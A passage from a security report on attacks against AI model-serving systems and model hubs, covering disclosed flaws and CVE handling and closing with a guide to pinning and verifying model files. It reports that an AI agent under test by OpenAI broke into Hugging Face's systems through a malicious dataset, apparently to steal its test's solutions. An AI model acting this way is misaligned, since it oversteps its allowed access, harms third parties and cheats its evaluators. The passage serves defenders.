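Outside reviewers at teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing the break-in. They had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. They noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. They did not find the function that could run code or the bug in the proxy. The missing password was serious even without those flaws, because it left NEAR AI dependent on the proxy alone.

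The public configuration files made both the warnings and Miller's explanation possible. A company with a private configuration could have suffered the same attack and reported only "a vulnerability in SGLang", and other operators could not have told which precautions had failed.

### Break-ins that the victims did not notice

NEAR AI detected its intruder, but other hosts of language models did not detect theirs. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials to AI services between July and November 2026, then watched for anyone who used them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing data from inside three providers for months, beginning with one in mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them.

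In the largest of these breaches, a thief tested some of the planted cloud keys within hours and tried to create new accounts to keep access. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers, removed the three providers from its platform. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the bait prompts.

These breaches don't count as attacks on serving frameworks. In the largest one, the stolen prompts included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying requests before they reached the framework. Miller reports that one of the three providers was apparently Phala, that its attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard, and that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protections.

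The study is more useful as an indication of how many break-ins go unreported. Victims can't report a break-in they haven't noticed, so the number of published incidents may be far below the real one. Planted credentials can reveal a theft without the victim's cooperation, but only if the thief uses them, and they seldom show how the attacker got in.

Attackers have also exploited the gateways in front of model servers. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* summarises Microsoft research on two LiteLLM flaws that attackers used to steal API keys and install XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Inference servers hold similar keys and have far more computing power, so the same attackers would have good reason to target them.

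### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

The closest known case to an attack through a model's custom code involved a dataset. In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose systems process datasets automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset ran code on a processing machine through a loader that accepted remote code and through a template in the dataset's configuration. From there, the intruder collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters.

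Hugging Face later published a more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which revises the account of the first of those routes. The dataset used a feature of the HDF5 file format to make the loader return local files, including the machine's secrets, but this did not run code. The code ran through the second route, a Jinja2 template. The intrusion therefore looks more like the chat template flaws in llama-cpp-python and SGLang, and less like an attack through custom Python, than the first disclosure suggested.

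The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. Hugging Face's systems processed the malicious file automatically, so the case shows that a file on a model hub can lead to a serious break-in on a production system even if nobody chooses to trust it. The same file might not have harmed a vLLM or SGLang server, because those don't use Hugging Face's dataset loader.

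Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models, datasets or software packages, which is the most important finding for operators who download models from the hub.

### A trending repository with malware

In May 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied the model's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

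The description told users to download the repository and start a script themselves, which was the main difference from the genuine model's instructions. The malware ran from this script, not when a program loaded the model. The script first printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

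Turning off `trust_remote_code` would have made no difference, because the user ran the script directly. Pinning the repository to one commit would not have stopped the script's behaviour from changing either, since the publisher could replace the command on the text-sharing site without changing any file in the repository. Most GPU servers run Linux, so the malware was a greater danger to engineers' Windows computers, but those computers may hold credentials for the servers.

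The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims, and nobody has published a count of people who ran the script. HiddenLayer considers both the download and like counts almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. The inflated counts probably helped the repository reach the top of the trending list, where real users would see it, so popularity on a hub is weak evidence that a model is safe.

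HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that contained a nearly identical script, which fetched commands from the same address. Their names imitated releases of popular models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and several mentioned the GGUF format, so someone looking for a compressed version of a new model could easily have found one. Hugging Face removed privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

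### No confirmed attack through trust_remote_code

None of these attackers used a model's custom code or bypassed trust_remote_code, and the advisories for the vLLM bypasses describe no attacks. No widely known incident is a confirmed case of the attack that the setting is meant to prevent.

Such attacks may really be rare, because attackers have easier options. The publisher of privacy-filter only had to write persuasive instructions, and NEAR AI's attacker didn't need anyone to load a model. An attacker who has persuaded someone to try an unfamiliar model may not need a bypass either, and can often just ask them to turn on `trust_remote_code`, as many honest publishers do.

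But the usual ways of detecting attacks would also tend to miss malicious repositories. A honeypot records only attackers who connect to it, so even thousands of decoy LMDeploy servers would miss an attacker who just publishes a model and waits for somebody to download it. To find such an attacker, researchers have to load models from the hubs and watch what happens, as Ali and Case did. Their work shows that people publish malicious models, but not whether any of those models ever ran on somebody's server.

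## How these flaws are reported, fixed and announced

Most of the flaws in serving frameworks and their libraries went through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developers time to fix it before publishing it. Operators need both a fix and a warning to install it, and the warning can come long after the fix. Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4372, which let a configuration field choose a kernel, nine days after the first report, but the CVE did not become public for another 81 days.

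### The route of a report

A researcher can report a flaw to the project, usually through a private form on GitHub, or to a bounty platform such as huntr, which takes reports about AI software and can pay for valid ones. Researchers can also report to CERT/CC, which contacts the developers on their behalf, agrees a publication date and writes its own notice. Some researchers use several routes at once. Orca Security, for example, reported SGLang's broker flaw to the project and to CERT/CC on the same day.

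Whoever receives the report checks whether the flaw is real, new and serious, a step called triage. The developers then write a patch and release it in a new version. Somebody publishes an advisory, and an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, which doesn't have to be the developer, publishes the CVE record. According to GCVE, huntr published the record for CVE-2026-4372. The record for LMDeploy's pickle flaw, MITRE's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026), came from the security company VulnCheck.

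Databases such as NVD and OSV copy these records and add details. Vulnerability scanners compare this information with the software on a machine. Companies that include the affected software in their products also have to issue their own updates. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) links to ten Red Hat update notices for one vLLM flaw, the hardcoded `True` in two model files.

### How vLLM handles a report

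vLLM has a vulnerability management team of four people. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes their work. They assess each report, develop a fix with the maintainers, draft an advisory with the reporter's help, and publish it once a release contains the fix. They try to keep the time between the first public information about a flaw and the release and advisory as short as possible.

vLLM's security policy, in its June 2026 version, sorts flaws into four classes:

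| Class | Typical effect | Usual CVSS score | Where the developers write the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | An outsider can run code without privileges or a user's help | 9.0 or higher | In private |
| High | Code execution in limited circumstances, such as a deployment on several machines | 7.0 to 8.9 | In private |
| Moderate | Denial of service or partial disruption | 4.0 to 6.9 | In public |
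| Low | Minor leaks, or flaws that need local or highly privileged access | Below 4.0 | In public |

The developers fix the lower two classes in public because those flaws don't allow code execution or a serious breach, and because more people can review and adopt a public fix. The drawback is that the patch may be visible long before any warning. Ferris (2026) reported a denial-of-service flaw on 26 October in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*. According to The Hacker News, vLLM had already released the later version 0.30.0 on 22 September, so the fix had been available for more than a month. By then, only operators who upgrade without waiting for a security notice had it.

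An earlier version of the policy had the same four classes but no rule about where to write fixes. That may explain why GitLab's entry for the hardcoded `True` flaw, which has a score of 8.8, links to a public pull request (a proposed code change).

vLLM also warns some organisations privately, typically a few days before a release. When Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced this arrangement, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. The 2026 policy also admits organisations with a large internal deployment, an established security team or a record of contributions to vLLM. Members can have an update ready on the day of the announcement. A small company running a few servers would probably not qualify and has to start from the public advisory.

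### Hugging Face, Nvidia and SGLang

An older version of Hugging Face's security policy directs researchers to a private bounty programme on HackerOne, which they must ask to join by email. Reports about Transformers have also gone through other platforms, and some did not progress beyond them.

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the developers, published several such cases in December 2025. Its *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Perceiver Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) gives the dates for one of them. The organisation submitted the report to a bounty programme on 16 October 2024, and Hugging Face closed it the next day as a duplicate. Five months later, the Zero Day Initiative asked for details of the fix. It published the flaw fourteen months after the first report, labelled "0Day", its term for flaws without a fix.

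Another report concerned code that reads Megatron-GPT2 model checkpoints. The bounty programme rejected it as out of scope, and the Zero Day Initiative replied that it wasn't asking for a reward. A company can reasonably decline to pay for a flaw in a little-used conversion script, but if the bounty programme is also the main way to report flaws, that decision can end the investigation too.

Nvidia has a central product security team. Under the instructions for RAPIDS, its collection of data-science libraries, researchers can report a flaw through a disclosure programme, by encrypted email or through GitHub's private form. The security team coordinates triage, the fix and the announcement in every case. The instructions set no deadlines, so they don't show that Nvidia is faster than the others, but a report is less likely to depend on whether one volunteer reads a notification.

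SGLang's maintainers have often not replied to vulnerability reports. According to Orca Security's timeline, they did not respond to a private report on GitHub on 4 February 2026, an invitation from CERT/CC on 9 February or a direct message on 17 February. CERT/CC then planned to ask CISA for help, wrote a patch itself and submitted it in early March. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) and two notices it published in July also report no response from the maintainers.

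The maintainers fixed the first three flaws within four weeks of publication and began replacing pickle, so they were paying some attention to security. But when maintainers say nothing, operators can't find out from them whether a fix is coming or which release has it.

PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, reports that the tracker for SGLang 1.0.0, released on 4 December 2026, listed two security changes that exist only in the development version. One adds API keys to the server for image-generation models, and the other stops SGLang from fetching media from private network addresses. The second seems to address CVE-2026-15974, a weakness published by CERT/CC on 30 July that let clients use an image address to reach internal services and read local files. Someone who upgraded to 1.0.0 after reading the tracker would wrongly think they had both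 changes.

### The timeline of CVE-2026-4372

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, published an unusually detailed account of its disclosure. The last date comes from VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, and the date for the CVE number comes from GCVE.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 August 2025 | Hugging Face releases Transformers 4.56.0, the first version with the flaw |
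| 23 February 2026 | Pluto Security reports the flaw to huntr |
| Late February | huntr's triage bot closes the report as a duplicate, and Pluto Security files a private report on GitHub |
| 2 March | A Hugging Face maintainer opens a public pull request, "Fix kernels security issue" |
| 3 March | Hugging Face merges the fix, and Pluto Security emails its security team |
| 4 March | Hugging Face releases Transformers 5.3.0 with the fix |
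| 18 March | huntr reserves the CVE number |
| 24 May | huntr publishes the CVE record |
| 4 June | Pluto Security publishes its analysis |

The researchers' first report was rejected after a bot matched it with one from February 2024 about a different issue. The platform then automatically lowered their credibility rating. Their second attempt, a private report on GitHub, nearly failed too because it may not have notified the right people, so they sent an email.

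Hugging Face responded quickly, releasing a fix on 4 March, nine days after it received the report on 23 February. Pluto Security counts ten days because it includes both dates. The CVE was published 81 days after the release, although huntr had reserved the number for 67 of those days. Pluto Security doesn't explain the wait.

### A public patch without an advisory

During those 81 days, the release notes for Transformers 5.3.0 were the only public notice of the flaw. They listed "several kernel-related issues including a security vulnerability" among routine repairs. They gave no severity and did not mention that the flaw let a publisher run code despite `trust_remote_code=False`.

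An attacker who compared the old and new code would have learned much more. The patch's two changes, to the configuration loop and the kernel loader, indicate where the attack starts and what it reaches. Anyone watching the repository could have read them on 2 March, two days before users could install a fixed release. Even once the release was out on 4 March, few users had a reason to install it quickly.

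A short delay before publishing details can be justified because it lets people upgrade before an explanation of the attack circulates, but this works only if users know the release is urgent. Hugging Face could have announced that 5.3.0 fixed a serious flaw and withheld the details for a few weeks. Attackers would have gained little from such a notice, since the pull request already had "security" in its title.

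### What the download figures measure

Pluto Security used public download records to estimate how quickly people moved to the fixed version of Transformers. It counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the 27 weeks before the fix, roughly 35% of all the library's downloads in that period. Fixed versions did not overtake vulnerable ones until 5 April. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week.

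Much of the fall from 35% to 23% came from growth in total downloads, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest. The 232 million vulnerable downloads over 27 weeks averaged about 8.6 million a week, and the later weekly number was only slightly lower.

These figures measure downloads, not people or machines. An automated build may download the library each time it runs, so one small team can account for thousands of downloads. A company can also download a version once, store it in an internal mirror or a container image, and install it on a thousand servers. The later figures leave out existing installations, so a server set up in January and never updated is not counted in May, although it is still vulnerable. The figures also don't show which systems had the kernels package as well.

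Pluto Security blames slow upgrades on release notes that drew little attention to the fix. The notes probably contributed, but many projects also pin their dependencies to one version and rarely revisit the choice. Three of the six most downloaded Transformers versions of all time are vulnerable 4.57 releases. Upgrading from these to 5.3.0 means moving to a new major version, which can require users to change their own code. A comparison with a well-publicised fix in the same library would help separate these causes, but Pluto Security doesn't make one. Its data also end too soon to show whether the CVE record sped up upgrades.

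### Records that overlap or disagree

vLLM's hardcoded `True` has two CVE numbers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27893 vllm* (2026) dates from 27 March and lists every version from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944 vllm* (2026) dates from 28 May and lists only version 0.14.1, probably because the reporter tested that one. Both concern a fixed setting in two model files, and the fuller descriptions name the same files, yet neither entry mentions the other. Anyone who counts vLLM's CVEs to judge how secure it is will count this defect twice.

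Scores also differ between organisations. NVD gives CVE-2025-66448, the flaw in vLLM's Nemotron configuration class, a score of 7.1. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48580* (2025) gives it 8.8. NVD assumes that the attack is difficult and that the attacker already has some privileges. Positive Technologies assumes neither, which seems more accurate, since anyone can open an account on a hub and publish a repository. Both scores fall in vLLM's High class, but a company that patches everything scored above 8 within a week would apply that deadline only if it used the higher score.

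The disagreement over CVE-2026-4372 was larger. Pluto Security proposed a score of 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8. GCVE's copy of the record shows that the lower score treats the attack as local, because the victim's own program loads the malicious file. The scores for the Nemotron flaw treat a very similar attack as coming over the network. So the difference between 7.8 and 8.8 is weak evidence of which flaw is more dangerous.

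Distributors may re-rate a flaw for their own products. In *CVE-2025-47277*, Red Hat rates vLLM's PyNcclPipe flaw as Moderate rather than Critical, partly because its products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default. Under vLLM's current policy, the same flaw would fit the High class, which includes code execution in multi-machine deployments. Red Hat's rating is reasonable for customers who keep its default settings, but not for someone who installs vLLM directly and opens the PyNcclPipe port.

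### What a scanner that relies on these records would miss

A typical scanner lists the packages on a machine and looks up each name and version number in a database. It doesn't test whether an attack works, so its results can only be as good as the database.

vLLM 0.16.0 contains the hardcoded `True`. A scanner that has the record for CVE-2026-27893 will report it, but one that has only the record for CVE-2026-4944 will miss it, because that record lists a single version. The record for CVE-2026-4372 is too broad, covering every Transformers version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security traced the flaw to 4.56.0, so scanners also warn about older releases that never had it. They will probably also warn about machines without the kernels package, because the record's list of affected software doesn't specify that the package must be installed. These false alarms waste time and lead people to ignore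 later warnings.

A scanner also can't report a flaw until a record of it exists. The record for CVE-2026-4372 appeared 81 days after the fix. According to MITRE, LMDeploy's pickle flaw became public on 29 July 2026, but VulnCheck didn't assign its CVE number until 19 August.

Some databases add further delay. CERT/CC published SGLang's file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-7302, on 18 May. The Python advisory database added its entry, OSV's *SGLang's multimodal generation runtime has an unauthenticated path traversal vulnerability* (2026), six weeks later, on 29 June. A scanner that used only that database would have missed the flaw until then.

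NVD no longer adds details, such as the machine-readable list of affected products, to every record. Without that list, some scanners can't match a record to an installed package. NVD's *CVE-2025-69872*, about a pickle flaw in the storage library DiskCache, has a notice that the record is not a priority "due to resource or other concerns".

Even an accurate entry can go out of date. Action1's *CVE-2026-7304* reports that SGLang has patched the scheduler, file-upload and logit processor flaws. CERT/CC's notice on the same three flaws, last revised the day it appeared, still says no patch exists. Action1 is a patching-software vendor, not the SGLang project, so its page is not firm confirmation of the patch.

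### Flaws published without a patch

Coordinators and security companies published several serious flaws in 2026 before a fix was available:

| Software and CVE | Developers told | Published | Interval | Later fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | 4 February | 11 March | 35 days | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302 and CVE-2026-7304 | 10 March | 18 May | 69 days | Reported by Action1 |
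| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Not stated | 16 July | Unknown | None named in the notice |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | 4 August | 1 September | 28 days | 5.17.0 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Not stated | 7 October | Unknown | 0.5.6 |

The main argument for publishing a flaw is that operators who know about it can often protect themselves without a patch. LMCache users could stop the cache server from listening on a routable address, and SGLang users could close a port or turn off a feature.

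Keeping a flaw secret also protects users only until someone else finds it. Antiproof independently found SGLang's broker flaw and reported it to the maintainers on 10 March, one day before Orca Security published. Two teams looking for flaws to report found this one within weeks of each other, so an attacker could have found it too.

Publishing a flaw may also prompt developers to fix it. When the first SGLang flaws became public, the maintainers had not answered for five weeks. CERT/CC named a fixed version on 7 April, less than four weeks after publication. OffSeq dates the advisory with LMCache's fix to 16 October, nine days after JFrog's disclosure. Neither case proves that publicity caused the fix, because the developers may already have been working on it. LMCache had release candidates for 0.5.6 at the time, though they still contained the flaw.

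The argument against publishing a notice is that it helps attackers immediately, while many operators never read it. The advice may also be impossible to follow. A company that shares a cache between machines can't restrict it to one machine without giving up the sharing. A firewall still leaves the cache open to any machine allowed through. According to The Hacker News, JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether they had already been attacked.

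The NEAR AI break-in shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards what effect announcing a flaw had. One of the six SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July, CVE-2026-15976, is in a function that replaces a model's weights while the server runs. Miller's account of the November break-in also involves such a function, but it may be a different one, because CERT/CC describes weights loaded from a Hugging Face repository and Miller describes data sent to the server. If the attacker did use CVE-2026-15976, the notice had been public for more than three months, long enough for NEAR AI to restrict the function and for the attacker to study it.

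The same notice covers CVE-2026-15977, which may affect operators who responded to that break-in by setting an administrator's key. SGLang's `/server_info` function returned API keys when the operator had configured only that key. According to PyTorchKR, SGLang 1.0.0 requires the administrator's key for its administrative functions, so operators should check whether their version still has the leak.

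On balance, publishing a flaw makes sense when developers don't respond and the notice includes a workable protection. Including a working attack, as Orca Security did while SGLang had no patch, is harder to justify. Operators can use the attack to test their own servers, but most can learn the same thing by checking whether the feature is on and the port is open, which doesn't help attackers.

### What AI-assisted bug finding has changed

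Researchers now use language models to look for this kind of flaw. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Anthropic's Claude Code to search the LiteLLM gateway for features that pass user input to something that executes it. The search found several problems, including a way to run code as root after logging in (CVE-2026-59821). The researchers also found a way around authentication and confirmed it worked on hundreds of exposed servers. This one project shows that the method can find serious flaws in AI infrastructure, but not how much faster it is than reading the code by hand.

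Organisations reserve CVE numbers in blocks and don't use all of them, so the highest number in a year doesn't show how many flaws were reported. The numbers for 2026 had passed 137,000 by 26 November, when OffSeq listed a flaw in LMDeploy as CVE-2026-137657. CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-27893 are more than 23,000 apart, although huntr reserved the first and vLLM's developers disclosed the second within ten days of each other. A CVE number also doesn't show whether the finder used AI.

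LMCache's experience in October shows the burden on a small project. The Hacker News reports that one GitHub user opened six security reports on 6 October, the day before JFrog's disclosure, and that the maintainers had confirmed none of them. By the afternoon of 7 October there were four new CVE records that appear to cover some of the same problems, according to the database Vuln Today. One describes another way to run code on the server without logging in (CVE-2026-107204). Nobody has said whether the user worked with an AI tool. Either way, the maintainers had to assess several serious claims in two days while still fixing the flaw JFrog had disclosed.

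Automated triage, an obvious response to more reports, can reject real flaws. For example, huntr's bot rejected the report of CVE-2026-4372 because it resembled an old one, and a human had to reverse the decision.

The evidence on how quickly attackers act is just as limited. A decoy LMDeploy server recorded an attack within 13 hours of an advisory's wider publication. vLLM can use a system called Ray to run across several machines. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that a flaw in Ray became public in November 2025, but that CISA announced active exploitation only in August 2026, giving US federal agencies three days to fix it. Attackers may have started before CISA's announcement. Neither case isolates the effect of AI, but attackers could still use the Ray flaw nine months after its disclosure on machines whose owners had not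 installed version 2.52.0.

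## Checking and pinning model files before they are served

Operators can control which model files reach their servers. A server that loads a model by name can get whatever is on the publisher's main branch at that moment, so a restart may load files the operator hasn't checked. It is safer to review one exact version of a model and serve only those files.

### From a public repository to a production server

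1. Choose the publisher and follow a link from its own website to the repository. Attackers register organisation names that resemble well-known ones, a trick described in Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*.
2. Prefer an architecture that the serving framework has built in. The model then needs no Python from the repository, and `trust_remote_code` can stay off.
3. Note the full commit ID of the version under review and use it for every download. A publisher can move a branch or a tag to different files, but a commit ID always refers to the same ones.
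4. Download the files in a separate job that has no cloud keys and can't reach production systems. Some of the later steps open untrusted files, and malicious code that runs there should find nothing worth stealing.
5. Scan the files. Scanners miss some attacks and raise many false alarms, but they are cheap to run and catch familiar malware.
6. Read any custom code, the configuration and the chat template, because scanners for model files mostly ignore them.
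7. Convert pickle weights to safetensors and leave the originals behind, so that the server never has to open a pickle.
8. Record a hash of every file or sign the whole set. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether someone has changed the copy.
9. Copy the files to an internal store that the servers can read but not write to. An intruder on one server then can't alter the model that the others load.
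10. Serve the model from that copy, with downloads from the hub turned off. A forgotten reference to an outside repository then causes an error instead of a download.

Reading custom code is usually the slowest step, so choosing a built-in architecture saves the most work. Red Hat's advice on vLLM's hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` was to block access to untrusted repositories, and the internal store also gives operators a practical way to do that.

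### When a model's name changes hands

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how a stranger can take over a trusted model's name. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Anyone can register it and upload a model under the old path, and programs that load the model by name will then get the new owner's files.

If the publisher deleted the account, the model stops loading until somebody registers the name, so users may notice. They are less likely to notice if the models were transferred first. For example, if a company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the models keep loading. Once a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model under the same path, the redirect ends and users get the stranger's model, with no outage in between.

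The researchers, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the environment serving it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited permissions. Google now checks its catalogue daily for models without an owner. The researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names anyone could register.

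These tests show that the attack works on major commercial platforms, but not that criminals have used it. Saraf and Balassiano don't specify whether their code ran from a pickle or a Python file, so it is unclear whether turning off `trust_remote_code` would have stopped the attack.

They recommend pinning to a commit but don't report testing it. It should work because Git calculates a commit's ID from its contents. The new owner can't realistically produce different files with the same ID, so the download would fail. Pinning to a branch or tag doesn't give this protection, because the new owner can create one with the same name.

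Operators can search their own code for model names that have become available to register. Saraf and Balassiano found such names in ordinary loading calls, default arguments, documentation and example notebooks. A name that redirects to a different author is a warning sign if the old account no longer exists.

### Pinning every repository that a model uses

A commit ID belongs to one repository, so a model that uses several repositories needs several pins. Transformers and vLLM have these options:

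| What to pin | Transformers | vLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and configuration | `revision` | `--revision` |
| Custom code in a second repository | `code_revision` | `--code-revision` |
| Tokenizer | `revision`, in the call that loads the tokenizer | `--tokenizer-revision` |

An example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* pins a custom model with `revision` alone. This is enough only if the Python code is in the same repository as the model, because code in a separate repository also needs `code_revision`. vLLM uses the default version for any of its three revision options that the operator omits, so setting all three explicitly is safest.

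Even `code_revision` has a gap. It holds a single value, but a model's configuration class and model class may come from two different outside repositories, and one commit ID can't pin both. A sturdier solution is to copy the reviewed Python files into the internal copy of the model and shorten the `auto_map` entries to match. With invented names, an entry would change like this:

```text
Before: other-org/shared-code--modeling_example.ExampleModel
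After:  modeling_example.ExampleModel
```

Transformers then looks for the class in the model's own folder. Without this edit, Transformers still fetches the code from the hub when it loads a local copy of the model with `trust_remote_code` on.

Using a branch name can also mix two versions of a model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the function that downloads a whole repository first resolves the branch name to one commit, but the function that fetches a single file doesn't. If the publisher updates the repository while a server is starting, the server could combine an old configuration with new weights.

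Pinning also keeps out the publisher's improvements and security fixes, so someone has to check for new commits and review them the same way.

### Downloading files and converting pickles

The `hf download` command can fetch a model without loading it. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a `--dry-run` option that lists the files and their sizes before downloading them. Its example is the GPT-2 repository, whose 26 files include the same weights in several formats, including safetensors and a pickle-based format. A server needs only one of these formats, so leaving out the others reduces the number of files to review.

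If the model uses a built-in architecture, the operator can also exclude its Python files as a backup to disabling `trust_remote_code`. If a flaw like those in vLLM or SGLang causes the server to ignore that setting, the folder has no Python to run, and with hub downloads turned off, the server can't fetch any through the usual loading functions. The model may fail to load, but that is better than running unapproved code.

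By default, the command uses any access token saved on the machine, so the job should run under an account that has none. If the model requires a login, the operator can supply a read-only token. Hugging Face's tools normally save the token in `~/.cache/huggingface`, which also contains the downloaded models, so copying the whole folder to a server also copies any saved token.

The other concerns `--local-dir`, which saves the files in a chosen folder. Repeating the command later without a commit ID replaces any files that have changed on the hub, including files a reviewer has already approved.

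Converting a pickle to safetensors requires loading it, so the conversion can trigger an attack. It should run in a disposable environment with no network access, using PyTorch 2.10.0 or later with `weights_only` on. Transformers' `save_pretrained` then writes the weights as safetensors.

Malicious code that runs during the conversion could alter the weights, but the publisher gains little from this, having already chosen the weights. Adding a Python file or changing the configuration is more dangerous, so the operator should take only the new safetensors files from the disposable environment and get everything else from the original download.

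### Reading custom code and configuration

Most model code is arithmetic on arrays, so a reviewer can start by looking for anything else. Network connections, commands that start other programs, functions that run text as Python, and downloads of further files all need an explanation. The repository's pin doesn't cover those downloaded files.

The reviewer should read the files named in every `auto_map` entry, including the entries in `tokenizer_config.json`, and every file those files import. Custom text-generation code is easy to miss because it is in a separate file, `custom_generate/generate.py`.

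The configuration needs the same care. In CVE-2026-4372, the attack began with a line in `config.json` that named an attention kernel. Pluto Security points out that even a careful reviewer might have let it through, because it looked like an ordinary performance option. One precaution is to check every value that looks like a repository name. Some are harmless, such as the value of `_name_or_path`, which usually records where the model came from.

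Chat templates are often short enough to read in full. vLLM's `--chat-template` option also lets operators supply their own reviewed template instead of the publisher's.

Reviewers can still miss malicious code, because publishers can disguise it and reviewers get tired. If nobody on the team can judge the code, choosing another model is safer than approving the code unread.

### What hashes and signatures prove

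A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different one. Operators can check a fresh download with `hf cache verify`, which compares the files' hashes with the hub's for a chosen commit. A match doesn't show that the hub's version is safe. The check has to happen before any conversion, since converted files won't match.

After the conversion, the operator records new hashes for the internal copy. An internal store is a mirror, and Siddiq and colleagues include tampered mirrors and caches among their attack scenarios. The list of hashes should be kept outside the model's folder, because an attacker who can change one file there can change both. The check should also detect extra files, since many tools test only the files on the list and would miss a new Python file added beside them.

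A signature solves the problem of where to keep the list. The signer calculates a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since.

Signing establishes a model's origin and integrity. It can also reveal that a publisher's account has been hijacked, unless the hijacker also has the signing key. But users need a trustworthy way to identify the publisher's key, because an attacker can sign files with their own key.

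A model with a valid signature can still be dangerous, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model and an honest publisher can sign a model without noticing a dangerous file in it.

Conversion breaks the publisher's signature because it changes the files. The operator should check that signature before converting the weights, then sign the result with the company's own key. If the servers accept only models signed with that key, an engineer can't skip the review by copying a new model straight into the store.

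### Serving from the internal copy

The example below is for a model that needs no custom code and already has safetensors weights. The names and commit ID are invented.

```bash
# In the download job
hf download example-org/example-model \
  --revision 0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567 \
  --exclude "*.py" \
  --local-dir /staging/example-model

# On the server, after the review
export HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1
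vllm serve /models/example-model \
  --load-format safetensors \
  --model-impl vllm \
  --no-trust-remote-code
```

The server loads the model from a folder, so nobody can redirect it by taking over a name on the hub. `--load-format safetensors` stops vLLM from falling back to pickle-based files. `--model-impl vllm` makes vLLM use its own implementation of the model instead of falling back to the one in Transformers. `trust_remote_code` is off by default, but explicitly disabling it in the command makes the decision visible to the next person who edits the command.

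Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to `1`, `ON`, `YES` or `TRUE`, in upper or lower case, stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the hub, so they raise an error if a file isn't in the cache. Any other value counts as off, so a server with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=enabled` would still download files.

Offline mode works only if the internal copy contains everything the server needs. vLLM operators can load the tokenizer and the configuration from different repositories with `--tokenizer` and `--hf-config-path`, and they need to review and copy each repository they use.

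Attention kernels are also in separate repositories, so downloading the model doesn't download them. The kernel loader that Pluto Security examined accepted a revision after the kernel's name and an @ sign, but didn't require one. Operators who don't need Hub Kernels can uninstall the `kernels` package. They should check for it even if they didn't install it themselves, because Pluto Security reports that Hugging Face's reference Dockerfiles include it.

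Operators who want to keep using the model's hub name can serve it from Hugging Face's cache. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, this works with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`. The reply appears to be automated, so the setup is worth testing by starting the server on a machine with no network connection, which also reveals any missing files.

The setting covers only requests to the hub. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* notes that other libraries may fetch files from elsewhere, such as GitHub. Malicious code can also ignore the setting and open its own connection. Preventing this requires limits on the running process.

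### Flaws that a reviewed file can still reach

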